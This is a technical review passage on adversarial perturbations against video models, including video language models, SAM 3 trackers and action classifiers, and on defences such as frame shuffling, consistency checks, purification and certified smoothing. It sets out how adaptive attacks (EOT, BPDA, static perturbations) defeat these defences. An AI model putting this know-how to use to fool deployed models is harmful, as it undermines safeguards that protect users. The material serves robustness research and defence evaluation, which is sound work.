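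A language model that grades answers against the correct ones, as in *CAVALRY-V*, handles these cases better, but its grades don't show whether an answer depended on the video. In one example, the attacked model correctly described non-Newtonian fluids, presumably from general knowledge. Asking every question once without the video would identify questions the model can answer without it.

Percentages can also make small differences in marks look large. CAVALRY-V's reported gain over the best earlier attack on MiniCPM-o 2.6 was 44.4%, but it lowered the mark from 1.72 on clean videos to 1.59, while the earlier attack lowered it to 1.63. On GPT-4.1 mini, the reported gain of 5.9% came from a difference of 0.01.

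### Flow consistency

A perturbation can stay in place on the screen, change at random, or move with the objects in the video. To measure the last of these, *CAVALRY-V* uses normalised flow consistency (NFC):

$$\text{NFC}=1-\frac{\|W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\|_2}{\|\delta_t\|_2}$$

W shifts the previous frame's perturbation along the optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel. If the perturbation moves exactly with the scene, the two terms in the numerator cancel and NFC is 1. If the shifted perturbation is the negative of the new one, NFC is −1. Two unrelated noise patterns of equal size give about −0.41, because the length of their difference is √2 times the length of either.

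The reported value for uniform random noise, −0.53, is close to this. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, and two earlier attacks, AnyAttack and GCMA, scored −4.07 and −5.99. Even a complete reversal gives only −1, so the paper's explanation that these perturbations move against the video's content can't account for scores this low. For one pair of frames to reach −5.99, the shifted earlier perturbation must be at least 5.99 times as large as the new one. The low averages therefore suggest that the size of the perturbations fluctuates sharply or that there is a problem in the calculation.

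The paper doesn't report NFC for the two attacks that hold a pattern fixed, although the formula works for them. In a shot without movement, a fixed pattern scores 1, higher than CAVALRY-V's average of 0.84. When the camera moves, the pattern stays in the same place on the screen, so the score falls. Without NFC values for these attacks, readers can't tell how much of CAVALRY-V's score comes from following motion and how much from scenes that barely move.

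*FeatureFool* reports a related index for a fixed pattern, based on the difference that remains after one frame is shifted onto the next. Lower values are better. The fixed pattern scored 3.2 against C3D on UCF101, while an attack that pastes patches onto the video scored 65.3. Neither index measures whether an attack succeeds or whether people notice it.

### Latency, coverage and delayed coverage

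An average score over a video doesn't show when an attack takes effect or whether the model recovers. Shen and colleagues introduced three measures for this with AUV. They begin by sorting frames into two sets:

- A frame is valid if the model's score on the clean video is above 0.3. The set of valid frames is $\mathcal{F}_v$.
- A valid frame has collapsed if the attack lowers its score by at least half. The set of collapsed frames is $\mathcal{F}_c$.

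A frame that scores 0.90 on the clean video has therefore collapsed at 0.45 but not at 0.46. The three measures are

$$\text{Lat}=\frac{\text{position of the first collapsed frame in }\mathcal{F}_v}{|\mathcal{F}_v|},\qquad \text{Cov}=\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{|\mathcal{F}_v|}$$

$$\text{Cov}_k=\frac{|\{t\in\mathcal{F}_c: t\ge k\}|}{|\{t\in\mathcal{F}_v: t\ge k\}|}$$

Latency (Lat) is how far into the valid frames the first collapse occurs, and equals 1 if no frame collapses. Coverage (Cov) is the share of valid frames that collapse. Delayed coverage (Cov<sub>k</sub>) is the share of valid frames from frame k onward that collapse when the attack begins at frame k.

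Suppose a video has 50 frames, all valid. The first collapse comes at the sixth frame, and 40 frames collapse in total. Latency is 6/50 = 0.12 and coverage is 40/50 = 0.8. Five of the 45 frames from the sixth onward did not collapse. If the attack instead starts at frame 20 and 24 of the remaining 31 frames collapse, delayed coverage is 24/31, or 0.77.

The table gives the results on SAM 3 as percentages, for DAVIS 2017 and the larger YouTube-VOS 2019, with different ways of marking the target:

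| Videos and prompt | Attack | Latency | Coverage | Delayed coverage (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS, masks | AUV | 5.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| DAVIS, masks | UAP-SAM2 | 52.5 | 35.9 | 43.6 |
| DAVIS, points | AUV | 2.2 | 90.3 | 88.6 |
| DAVIS, points | UAP-SAM2 | 10.4 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| YouTube-VOS, masks | AUV | 8.6 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| YouTube-VOS, masks | UAP-SAM2 | 50.9 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| YouTube-VOS, boxes | AUV | 7.0 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
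| YouTube-VOS, boxes | UAP-SAM2 | 36.1 | 56.6 | 63.5 |

AUV is much faster and more thorough than the older attack when the user marks the target with a mask. With point prompts, the older attack's coverage on DAVIS comes within about 5 points of AUV's, so a comparison that used only point prompts would have made the two attacks look similar.

UAP-SAM2's latency of 52.5% is an average in which videos where the attack never succeeds count as 100%. An attack that broke half the videos at the 5% mark and never broke the others would have the same average, so the figure doesn't mean that UAP-SAM2 typically needs half a video to take effect. Reporting the share of videos with no collapse, and the latency of the rest, would distinguish failed attacks from slow ones. Latency is also relative to video length, so 5% is five frames in a video of 100 valid frames and 50 in a video of 1,000.

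Shen and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of persistence, but AUV perturbs every frame, so high coverage may only mean that the attack succeeds separately on many frames. Coverage also doesn't account for the order of frames. Forty collapsed frames could be one long failure or many short ones, which matters for software that can bridge a gap of a few frames.

For UAP-SAM2, delayed coverage is higher than coverage, more likely because it leaves out the first 19 frames than because starting late makes the attack stronger. In those frames, the target still looks much as it did when the user marked it, so it is easier to follow. Comparing both attacks on the same frames, from frame 20 on, would show how much starting late weakens the attack.

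Of these measures, only delayed coverage shows that an attacker who expects to join a stream after tracking has begun would gain very little from also training on the first frame. On DAVIS with masks, a version of AUV trained only on later frames had a coverage of just 64.9%, but its delayed coverage was 87.8%, almost equal to the full attack's 88.1%.

### Frames are not independent samples

A test on 30 videos of 100 frames each yields 3,000 results, but they contain much less information than 3,000 independent trials. If a tracker has lost its target in frame 40, it has probably lost it in frame 41 too. This dependence can greatly affect the standard error, which measures how much a result would vary between samples.

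If an attack succeeds on 50% of 3,000 frames and the frames are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/3000}$, or 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 52%. If the attack instead succeeds or fails on each of the 30 videos as a whole, there are only 30 independent results. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/30}$, or 9.1 points, and the interval widens to about 32% to 68%.

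Most tests fall somewhere between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for language model tests with related questions, and the same formula suits frames. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score of frame i in video c, $\bar s$ for the average and n for the total number of frames, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

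SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum has one term for each ordered pair of frames in the same video. If frames vary independently, the positive and negative products roughly cancel. If each video succeeds or fails as a whole, every product is 0.25, and the 100 × 99 pairs in each of the 30 videos bring the sum to 74,250. Dividing by 3,000² and adding SE² gives 0.00833, whose square root is again 9.1 points. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between frames of one video raises the standard error from 0.9 to about 3 points.

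In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should choose clusters based on how they drew the sample or assigned the treatment, not just on whether results are correlated. Video researchers collect whole videos, so the video is the natural cluster, and it includes all clips from that video and all questions about it.

DAVIS 2017 has only 30 validation videos. With masks, AUV's coverage was 53 points higher than UAP-SAM2's, a gap far too large to be chance, because its standard error can be at most about 14 points. With point prompts, AUV's coverage was 90.3% and the SegPGD attack's was 86.4%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few videos. Since both attacks ran on the same videos, one could test this by computing the difference for each video and then the standard error of the mean difference.

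Universal perturbations add another source of variation, the training run. All 30 videos receive the same pattern from one run, so a standard error over videos doesn't show how much a second run would change the result. Measuring that requires repeated training. Variation between runs may matter for AUV, since a smaller budget sometimes produced a stronger attack.

### Visibility in motion

A change that is invisible in a still frame may be obvious when the video plays. If an attacker alternately adds 8 to and subtracts 8 from a grey wall's colour value of 120, the wall switches between 128 and 112. Either value looks like ordinary grey when the video is paused, but at 30 frames per second the cycle repeats 15 times a second, which may appear as flicker. Noise that changes in every frame can look like shimmering grain. Conversely, a strong change to a single frame lasts only 33 milliseconds,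 so a viewer who would notice it on pause may miss it during playback.

The usual picture-quality scores don't measure how a perturbation changes from one frame to the next. Structural similarity, for example, compares each attacked frame with its original, so the average over a video doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Bin Jahlan and colleagues call their attack imperceptible based on this score, but report no test with viewers.

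Vision research offers better tools for measuring how visible changes between frames are. *Perceptual Visibility Model for Temporal Contrast Changes in Periphery* (2022) traces measurements of human sensitivity to changing patterns back to 1952. These measurements show that visibility depends on both how fast a pattern changes and how fine it is. *elaTCSF* (2025) presents a model that predicts how sensitive people are to flicker and at what frequency it stops being visible. Researchers could use such a model to weight slow and fast changes differently in an attacker's budget, whereas a cap of 8/255 treats them alike.

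Tests with human viewers are rare, and few concern flicker. Pony and colleagues found that a smoother flicker is harder to notice, but they relied on their own judgement of one video. Hwang and colleagues ran a more informative test because they showed people both perturbed frames as stills and the clips that contained them, at four perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

Two other studies instead tested whether attacked videos look natural. *StyleFool* (2022) recruited 160 people for tests of an attack that changes a video's visual style. In one test, they watched an attacked video and its original side by side and could answer that either, both or neither was real, or that they couldn't judge. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) asked viewers whether the logo added by its attack affected the video's meaning. Viewers rated more than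 half of the attacked videos "very unaffected", but a video can get that rating even if the logo is plainly visible.

A direct test of flicker would show people the same clip at normal speed with two noise patterns of equal budget, one static and one that changes in every frame. Any difference in detection would then come only from the change between frames.

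## Defences that use the order of frames

A defender can also make use of the similarity between neighbouring frames by reordering them, averaging them or predicting one from another. These changes do little damage to the video but make many perturbations ineffective. An attacker who expects this defence can switch to a perturbation that stays the same over time, which is usually weaker but often still strong enough to work.

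### Shuffling the frames

In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first tested how much action classifiers depend on motion. They used four convolutional models and 1,900 videos from Kinetics-400 that all four classified correctly. When they replaced every frame of a video with copies of a single frame, which removes all motion, the models still classified 62% to 69% of the videos correctly. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy less, even when they shuffled the whole clip.

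A model can often identify the action from objects and backgrounds. One video of horse riding at a horse farm kept its label in all 100 random frame orders, while a video of someone eating chips in front of a wooden wall often lost it. Shuffling also leaves some information about motion. A small network trained on artificial videos whose eight classes differed only in the direction of motion was right 28.7% of the time after complete shuffling, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

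The defence builds a new clip from the old one:

1. For position t, pick a random starting frame at most $h_1$ frames before or after t, but not t itself.
2. Copy $h_2$ consecutive frames from there, so that some motion stays intact.
3. Move on by $h_2$ positions and repeat until the clip is full.
4. Classify the result, do the same with nine more random clips, and combine the ten answers.

For example, with $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 3$, positions 10 to 12 might receive frames 14 to 16. Some frames appear twice and others not at all.

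The table gives the percentage of videos classified correctly, with a budget of 4/255 for the attack:

| Model | Attacked, no defence | Clean, shuffled | Attacked, shuffled | Shuffled, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 2.3 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 8.3 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| X3D | 1.8 | 90.8 | 37.6 | 52.2 |

Shuffling almost cancelled the attack on I3D and SlowFast but worked poorly on X3D, where removing noise from individual frames kept 74.4%. Perturbations for X3D still work when moved to a nearby frame, so changing the order weakens them less. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the defence works, because Hwang and colleagues chose $h_1$ and $h_2$ for each model from results on the same videos.

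### Pattern over time or position in the clip

Shuffling could weaken a perturbation for two reasons. The perturbation might form a pattern over time that shuffling breaks up, or each frame's part of it might work only at its original position. To test the first explanation, Hwang and colleagues compared the ordinary joint attack with two attacks that ignore patterns over time. The numbers are again percentages classified correctly, without a defence:

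| Model | All frames optimised jointly | Each frame optimised separately | One static perturbation for all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3 | 1.0 | 17.9 |
| SlowFast | 2.3 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| ir-CSN | 8.3 | 11.8 | 26.6 |
| X3D | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8.3 |

The table shows that patterns over time help these attacks but aren't necessary, which is weaker than their conclusion that such patterns are important for a successful attack. Optimising the frames separately lowered the success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points, and even a static perturbation fooled the models on 72% to 92% of videos. The gain from a pattern over time might be larger at a smaller budget, because at this one the joint attack already succeeds almost every time.

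A perturbation's position in the clip seems to matter more than its fit with the picture beneath it. Repeating one frame of an attacked video, with its perturbation, through the whole clip raised accuracy to between 46% and 61%. Every copy of the perturbation still fitted the picture, but only one was in the position for which the attacker had computed it. This agrees with the finding in *Just One Moment* that I3D and SlowFast give some positions far more weight than others.

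An attacker can use the same perturbation in every frame so that shuffling the frames doesn't rearrange it. The 2021 experiments didn't try a static perturbation against the shuffled models, but Tang and colleagues ran a similar test in *FeatureFool*. They added one pattern to all frames, and more than 60 of their 100 attacked videos still fooled the classifier after shuffling. Two other attacks kept a success rate of about 40%.

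### Attacking through the shuffle

An adaptive attacker can also optimise against the shuffling. The usual method is expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker draws several random frame orders, computes the gradient for each, and updates the perturbation using the average. Gradients through a shuffle are easy to compute because the gradient at each position goes back to the frame that was copied there.

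Hwang and colleagues ran an EOT attack (last column of the first table) and suggested that it failed because there are too many possible frame orders to cover. But all four models did better against this attack than against the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence could still have run the ordinary attack, so the test was too weak to show that shuffling resists adaptive attacks.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, repeated the test with two models and about 100 videos each from UCF101 and Kinetics-400, at the same budget. Shuffling kept accuracy at 74% to 86% against PGD without knowledge of the defence. Accuracy fell to between 3% and 6% against EOT with 20 random draws per step, combined with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). BPDA replaces a defence with a simpler function when computing gradients, often one that leaves the video unchanged.

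An attacker doesn't need to know about the shuffling. An older attack called TT lowered accuracy to between 4% and 13% without accounting for it, by combining gradients from several rearranged versions of a video. Perturbations that work in many arrangements evidently exist, and ordinary PGD misses them only because it doesn't optimise for them.

The October 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, which tests defences adaptively where possible, found almost no benefit from shuffling frames. Averaged over its models, accuracy under I-FGSM was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without. Rotating the picture, which doesn't involve time, raised accuracy to 14.0%. Goodfellow's objection to randomness that follows a fixed rule applies to shuffling, since an attacker can average over the possible orders.

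### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

Consistency checks leave the video as it is and look for frames that don't fit. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, proposed a check that uses only past frames, so it also suits a stream:

1. A flow network estimates how far each pixel moved between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. The detector adds a little random noise to these movements and shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly. This gives a "pseudo frame", which should look like the current frame.
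3. The model under protection processes both frames.
4. The detector compares the two outputs and flags the current frame if they differ too much. It can repeat this with several earlier frames.

If an attacker has perturbed only the current frame, the pseudo frame consists of clean pixels and gives the correct output, which doesn't match the output for the current frame. If the attacker has perturbed every frame separately, the pseudo frame carries a different perturbation, which doesn't fit its new position.

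The comparison depends on the task. For object detection, the defence takes each box found in the pseudo frame, measures its best overlap with any box in the current frame, and averages the results. Two boxes with best overlaps of 0.9 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8. This measure ignores box labels, so it would not detect an attack that changed "person" to "bicycle" without moving the box.

Xiao and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks less consistent than a randomly chosen clean one. For attacks computed separately on each frame, AUC was 97% to 100% across segmentation, pose estimation and object detection. In object detection, stronger perturbations were harder to detect when the defence used one earlier frame, with AUC falling from 98.3% at a perturbation limit of 2 colour steps to 83.5% at 32 steps. Using five earlier frames kept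 it at about 95%.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean frames, it raises 1,080 false alarms in an hour of video at 30 frames per second. Detection can also be slow. Xiao and colleagues report that it takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, up to 12 times the interval between frames. A later detector, *PAT* (2021), takes only 0.01 seconds per video on average. Detection also doesn't restore the correct output. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes another defence that rebuilds attacked frames from clean neighbours, but says this defence had been tested only against black-box attacks.

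For their adaptive test, Xiao and colleagues looked for a perturbation that produces the attacker's chosen output on both the current frame and the pseudo frames:

$$\min_{\delta_t}\ L\big(f(x_t+\delta_t)\big)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}L\Big(f\big(W(x_{t-i},\,R(x_{t-i},x_t+\delta_t)+\alpha_n)\big)\Big)$$

L measures the distance from the chosen output, R is the flow network, W shifts the pixels, and $\alpha_n$ is random noise, drawn N = 30 times per step. The detection rate stayed almost the same.

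In this formula, the attacker perturbs only the current frame and the earlier frames $x_{t-i}$ are fixed, so the attacker can change a pseudo frame only by making the flow network move old pixels to the wrong places. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* found that white-box attacks can steer such networks towards any chosen output, although universal perturbations can't. But to fool the video model, the rearranged pixels would also have to form a convincing false scene, which is hard to achieve with one faint perturbation.

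An attacker who controls the whole stream has easier options, such as making the perturbation move with the scene. Shifting an earlier frame then carries the perturbation along, and both frames can give the same wrong output. *CAVALRY-V*, with a flow consistency of 0.84, comes fairly close to doing this. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) describes an attack that alters a video's content while keeping its motion and appearance consistent. The attack ranked in the top two on all five of the paper's measures of consistency over time. Neither result shows that the attack would evade AdvIT, because a video can look consistent while the model's outputs vary between frames.

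Comparing the current frame with a pseudo frame may not detect attacks on memory. After a first-frame attack on SAM 2, all later frames are clean, but the memory is corrupted. If the check processes both the current frame and the pseudo frame with that memory, both outputs will probably be wrong in the same way. The first frame also has no earlier frame to compare with.

### Averaging, skipping and dropping frames

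A defender can also smooth a video over time before the model processes it. How much of a perturbation this removes depends on how the perturbation changes from frame to frame. The table shows what share of its average size remains in three simple cases:

| Operation | Unrelated noise in each frame | Noise alternating between + and − | Same noise in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each frame with the next | 71% | 0% | 100% |
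| Replace each frame with the average of its two neighbours | 71% | 100%, with signs reversed | 100% |
| Average five frames | 45% | 20% | 100% |
| Drop 30% of frames and fill the gaps with copies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing can't remove a static perturbation, such as the universal pattern that Shen and colleagues trained on SAM 3, however many frames it averages, and it blurs anything that moves.

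The most detailed experiments come from work where the roles are reversed. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, add noise to a person's videos so that nobody can use them to generate convincing fakes. The video's owner is technically the attacker here, and the forger tries to filter the noise out. To measure what survives an operation S, they use the retention rate

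$$\rho=\frac{\|E(S(X+\Delta))-E(S(X))\|_2^2}{\|E(X+\Delta)-E(X)\|_2^2}$$

where E is the encoder of the video generator, X the clean video and Δ the perturbation. The rate is near 1 if the perturbation disturbs the encoder as much after the operation as before, and near 0 if the operation has made it harmless.

The tests covered seven operations: the four in the table, averaging with Gaussian weights, removing fast changes with a low-pass filter, and halving the frame rate before restoring it. When the perturbations in different frames were unrelated, retention fell to nearly zero under all seven.

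Huang and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which cancels unrelated noise. That can't be the full explanation, because dropping frames involves no averaging and leaves about 70% of the perturbed frames in place. The perturbation probably also depends on the exact arrangement of the frames, as in the shuffling experiments. In another test by Huang and colleagues, a perturbation optimised for a 25-frame video lost most of its effect when they cut the video to its last nine frames.

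Their own method is in effect an adaptive attack on smoothing. It uses a pattern of nine frames that repeats throughout the video, and has two features meant to help it survive:

- Each frame of the pattern is the average of all earlier ones plus an adjustment of its own, which keeps the pattern steady.
- Training includes a second loss, computed after averaging each frame with the next, so the optimisation runs through a filter.

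The next table shows how closely faces in the generated videos resembled the real person after a forger trained a generator on the protected videos. Lower scores mean more of the protection survived. The score for unprotected videos was 0.623.

| Perturbation | No filter | Box filter | Gaussian filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, computed for each video | 0.001 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.503 |
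| Repeating pattern, trained through averaging | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| Repeating pattern, kept steady | 0.061 | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| Repeating pattern with both | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.097 |

Filtering removed most of the effect of ordinary PGD, but hardly any of the effect of the pattern that was both kept steady across frames and trained through a filter. Keeping the pattern steady helped the attack withstand filtering more than training through a filter did, but steady patterns were weaker on unfiltered video. Static perturbations were also weaker than joint ones in the classifier tests.

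All three filters in the table smooth the video, as does the averaging used in training, so they are closer to the training conditions than Huang and colleagues suggest. Generators trained on videos with dropped or reordered frames would have been a harder test. The noise was also strong, with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

Smoothing appears to work less well as a defence for classifiers. Plinskiy and colleagues tested a temporal median filter, which replaces each colour value with the middle value from neighbouring frames. With the filter, accuracy under the I-FGSM attack was 3.8%, slightly lower than with no defence.

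### Purification with a video generator

Purification tries to remove the perturbation by partly regenerating the video. The defender adds noise to the attacked video and lets a diffusion model, the type of generator that turns noise into footage, clean it up. Jiang and colleagues adapted this idea to video in VideoPure:

1. Encode the clip and run the generator backwards for six steps, which gradually turns the clip into noise. At each step, use the noise predicted for the first frame in all frames, so that the generator later restores the main content but not the fine detail of the perturbation.
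2. Run the generator forwards again, keeping its estimate of the clean clip at every step.
3. Adjust each estimate to move it away from the attacked input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
4. Classify all seven estimates and take the most common label.

The table gives the percentage of videos classified correctly with a budget of 4/255:

| Attack | UCF101, Non-local | UCF101, SlowFast | Kinetics-400, Non-local | Kinetics-400, SlowFast |
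|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98 | 91 | 93 |
| PGD, unaware of the defence | 94.1 | 75.2 | 90 | 82 |
| PGD with BPDA | 100 | 90.1 | 98 | 91 |
| EOT with BPDA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 98 | 93 |
| PGD with DiffAttack | 89.1 | 63.4 | 81 | 71 |
| TT, unaware of the defence | 55.4 | 68.3 | 61 | 66 |

These results look far better than those for shuffling, but they show the same warning sign. Both BPDA attacks were weaker than plain PGD, which ignores the defence, so the gradients they followed were evidently misleading. On the Non-local model, they left accuracy higher than with no attack. At a budget of 16/255 on UCF101, that model's accuracy was 100% under PGD with BPDA and 73.3% under plain PGD.

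Jiang and colleagues partly intended this, since they describe the voting as a way to trap the attacker's search. Hiding useful gradients is weak protection, because another attack may find better ones. DiffAttack, which estimates gradients through the diffusion process more accurately, lowered accuracy more than BPDA did in all four cases. The lowest figure in each column, between 55% and 66%, is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack.

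Jiang and colleagues also ran a stronger test with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and accuracy was 73.3%. They tested only 30 videos because one of AutoAttack's components took 10.3 hours per video. The defence takes 8.5 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card to process a 32-frame clip, which is about one second of footage, so it is too slow for a live stream.

The links between frames also contribute less than expected from the design. Adding the rule that keeps neighbouring frames consistent did not change accuracy under PGD, raised it from 51.4% to 55.4% under TT, and lowered it from 82.2% to 80.2% under a version of TT adapted to the defence. With about 100 videos, differences this small could be due to chance.

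Defences for deepfake detectors have similar limits. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) tested its defence, SpInShield, against white-box attackers who optimised a separate frequency mask for each video. SpInShield's average AUC was 66.0%, compared with 59.5% for the best competing method and 46.7% for an ordinary VideoMAE model. The defence helped, but guessing gives 50%, so SpInShield would still confuse many real and fake videos under this attack.

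Video language models create a further difficulty because they skip most frames. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested VideoPure and ten image defences on five such models. The attacks hid harmful footage in harmless videos, whereas the defences were designed to counter faint added noise. VideoPure did no better than the image defences, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between sampled frames, which remove the continuous motion it relies on. AdvIT's flow estimates would probably be less accurate too, because at two frames per second neighbouring frames are half a second apart. A defender could run either method on the full video before sampling, but would then have to process the frames that the model skips to save time.

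## Guarantees and training against attackers who react to earlier frames

A defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one, as frame shuffling did. A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no attack within a given budget can push a model's performance below a certain level. Most guarantees cover one input at a time. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee against attackers who react to earlier frames, but it weakens as the sequence gets longer. Their 2023 guarantee does not weaken with length, but it applies only to models that use a short sliding window.

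### Randomised smoothing for one input

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value. A small perturbation may change the model's answer on one exact image. But as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, it can't change the majority, because a small shift hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies. If the model gives the same answer on a share p of the copies, and p is more than half, that answer stays in the majority for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

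$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.51. The same argument shows that a perturbation of size ε can lower the share from p to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma)$.

### Why the proof fails for a sequence

This proof compares two Gaussian distributions that differ only by a shift. In a sequence, the attacker may learn something about the noise already drawn from the model's outputs, and can use it to choose the next perturbation.

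Suppose a video has two frames, each a single number with a clean value of 0, and the noise has σ = 1. The attacker can tell from the model's first output whether the first noisy number was positive, and adds 1 to the second frame if it was or subtracts 1 if it wasn't. The two noisy numbers would otherwise be independent, but the attack gives them a correlation of 0.56 and doubles the variance of the second. A fixed shift would change neither the correlation nor the variance, so the attacked distribution is not a shifted Gaussian and the standard proof doesn't apply.

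### Policy Smoothing

In *Policy Smoothing*, Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee that does apply. The attacker perturbs each frame once, when it arrives, within a total ℓ2 budget B:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B$$

The defender adds one draw of Gaussian noise to each new frame, and the agent acts on the noisy frame. The defence doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies, so it needs almost no extra computation.

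The guarantee concerns the whole run. Let h be 1 if the run counts as a success by some chosen standard, such as a total reward above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the agent succeeds with probability at least p without an attacker, then for every attacker a within the budget

$$P_a(h=1)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

For an agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time, this guarantees a success rate of at least 87% when B is half of σ, 74% when B equals σ, and 36% when B is twice σ.

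The first step of the proof reduces the problem to deterministic attackers, whose perturbations follow a fixed rule. This is enough because a randomised attacker's success rate is an average over its random choices, so at least one fixed set of choices has a success rate at least as high.

The next step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) to find the definition of success that an attack can damage most. For example, suppose a run can end in three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 normally and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 under attack. Among definitions of success that normally have a probability of at least 0.5, the worst counts only the first ending, whose probability falls to 0.3. In general, the worst definition counts the outcomes whose probability the attack reduces by the largest proportion.

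When the attacker reacts to earlier noise, this set of outcomes can be very complicated. The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, the main result of the paper, replaces it with a simple one. It uses an attacker s who spends the whole budget B on a single colour value of the first frame and then stops. Let r be a complete record of a run, including the noise, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_s$ be the probability densities of r without an attacker and with attacker s. For some constant q ≥ 0, define

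$$\Gamma=\{\,r:\ \mu_s(r)\le q\,\mu_0(r)\,\}$$

The lemma states that, for every deterministic attacker a,

$$P_0(h=1)\ge P_0(\Gamma)\quad\Rightarrow\quad P_a(h=1)\ge P_s(\Gamma)$$

In words, no attacker can do more damage in the worst case than the simple attacker does. The proof works backwards from the last frame:

1. Fix everything that happened before the last perturbation. That perturbation is then a fixed vector. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so only the vector's length matters. The attacker can put all the remaining budget on one colour value without weakening the attack.
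2. The last perturbation now depends on earlier events only through the amount of budget left. One frame earlier, both remaining perturbations are therefore fixed, and together they act as one shift. If their lengths are 3 and 4, the combined length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Moving the whole 5 into the earlier frame leaves the worst-case probability unchanged.
3. Repeat this until the whole budget is in the first frame.

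The problem is now to shift a single Gaussian number by B, which gives the formula above. This is the formula for one input, with B as the size of the perturbation to the whole sequence. Reacting to earlier noise may help an attacker against a particular model, but it can't push performance below the formula's limit.

The limit is also the best possible without further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-move game in which the agent wins if the first number it observes, including noise, is below a threshold. An attacker can lower the agent's chance of winning this game exactly to the limit.

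### Results in Pong and other games

In one test, an agent played Pong using the latest four frames of the screen, each a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. The game ended at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps, and the agent scored 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The game also randomly repeated some of the agent's moves. Otherwise, an agent could have memorised a winning sequence of moves and ignored the screen, which would have made the agent perfectly robust but the test useless.

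Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 games and, for comparison, attacked an agent without smoothing. The attack saved its budget for moments when a wrong move would badly hurt the score. The smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than the undefended agent's score under this attack. The same was true in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. This is a strong result because it compares the smoothed agent's worst case with the damage from one particular attack.

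When they adapted the attack to the smoothed agent, it did much less damage than the guarantee allows. They note that the guarantee could overstate the possible damage, or the attack could have been weak. Their attack chose each perturbation by averaging over 128 random noise samples, but the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker can't predict.

In Cartpole, an undefended agent that used five frames was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest. The latest frame contains everything the agent needs for this task, so the extra frames mainly gave the attacker more numbers to exploit.

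The guarantee failed for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals. The formula allows for a game in which one early perturbation affects every later reward, but each round of Pong is nearly independent of the last. An attacker who uses the same budget in each of 21 rounds needs a total budget √21, or about 4.6, times as large as for one round. If the budget for one round is half of σ, an agent with a 95% chance of reaching its target is guaranteed at least an 87% chance under attack over one round, but only 26% over a full game.

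The theorem also applies outside games. For a tracker, success could mean following the target in at least 90% of frames. The guarantee would hold even for a model with a memory bank, because the proof does not depend on how the model uses earlier frames. The guarantee also covers systems whose outputs change what the camera records next.

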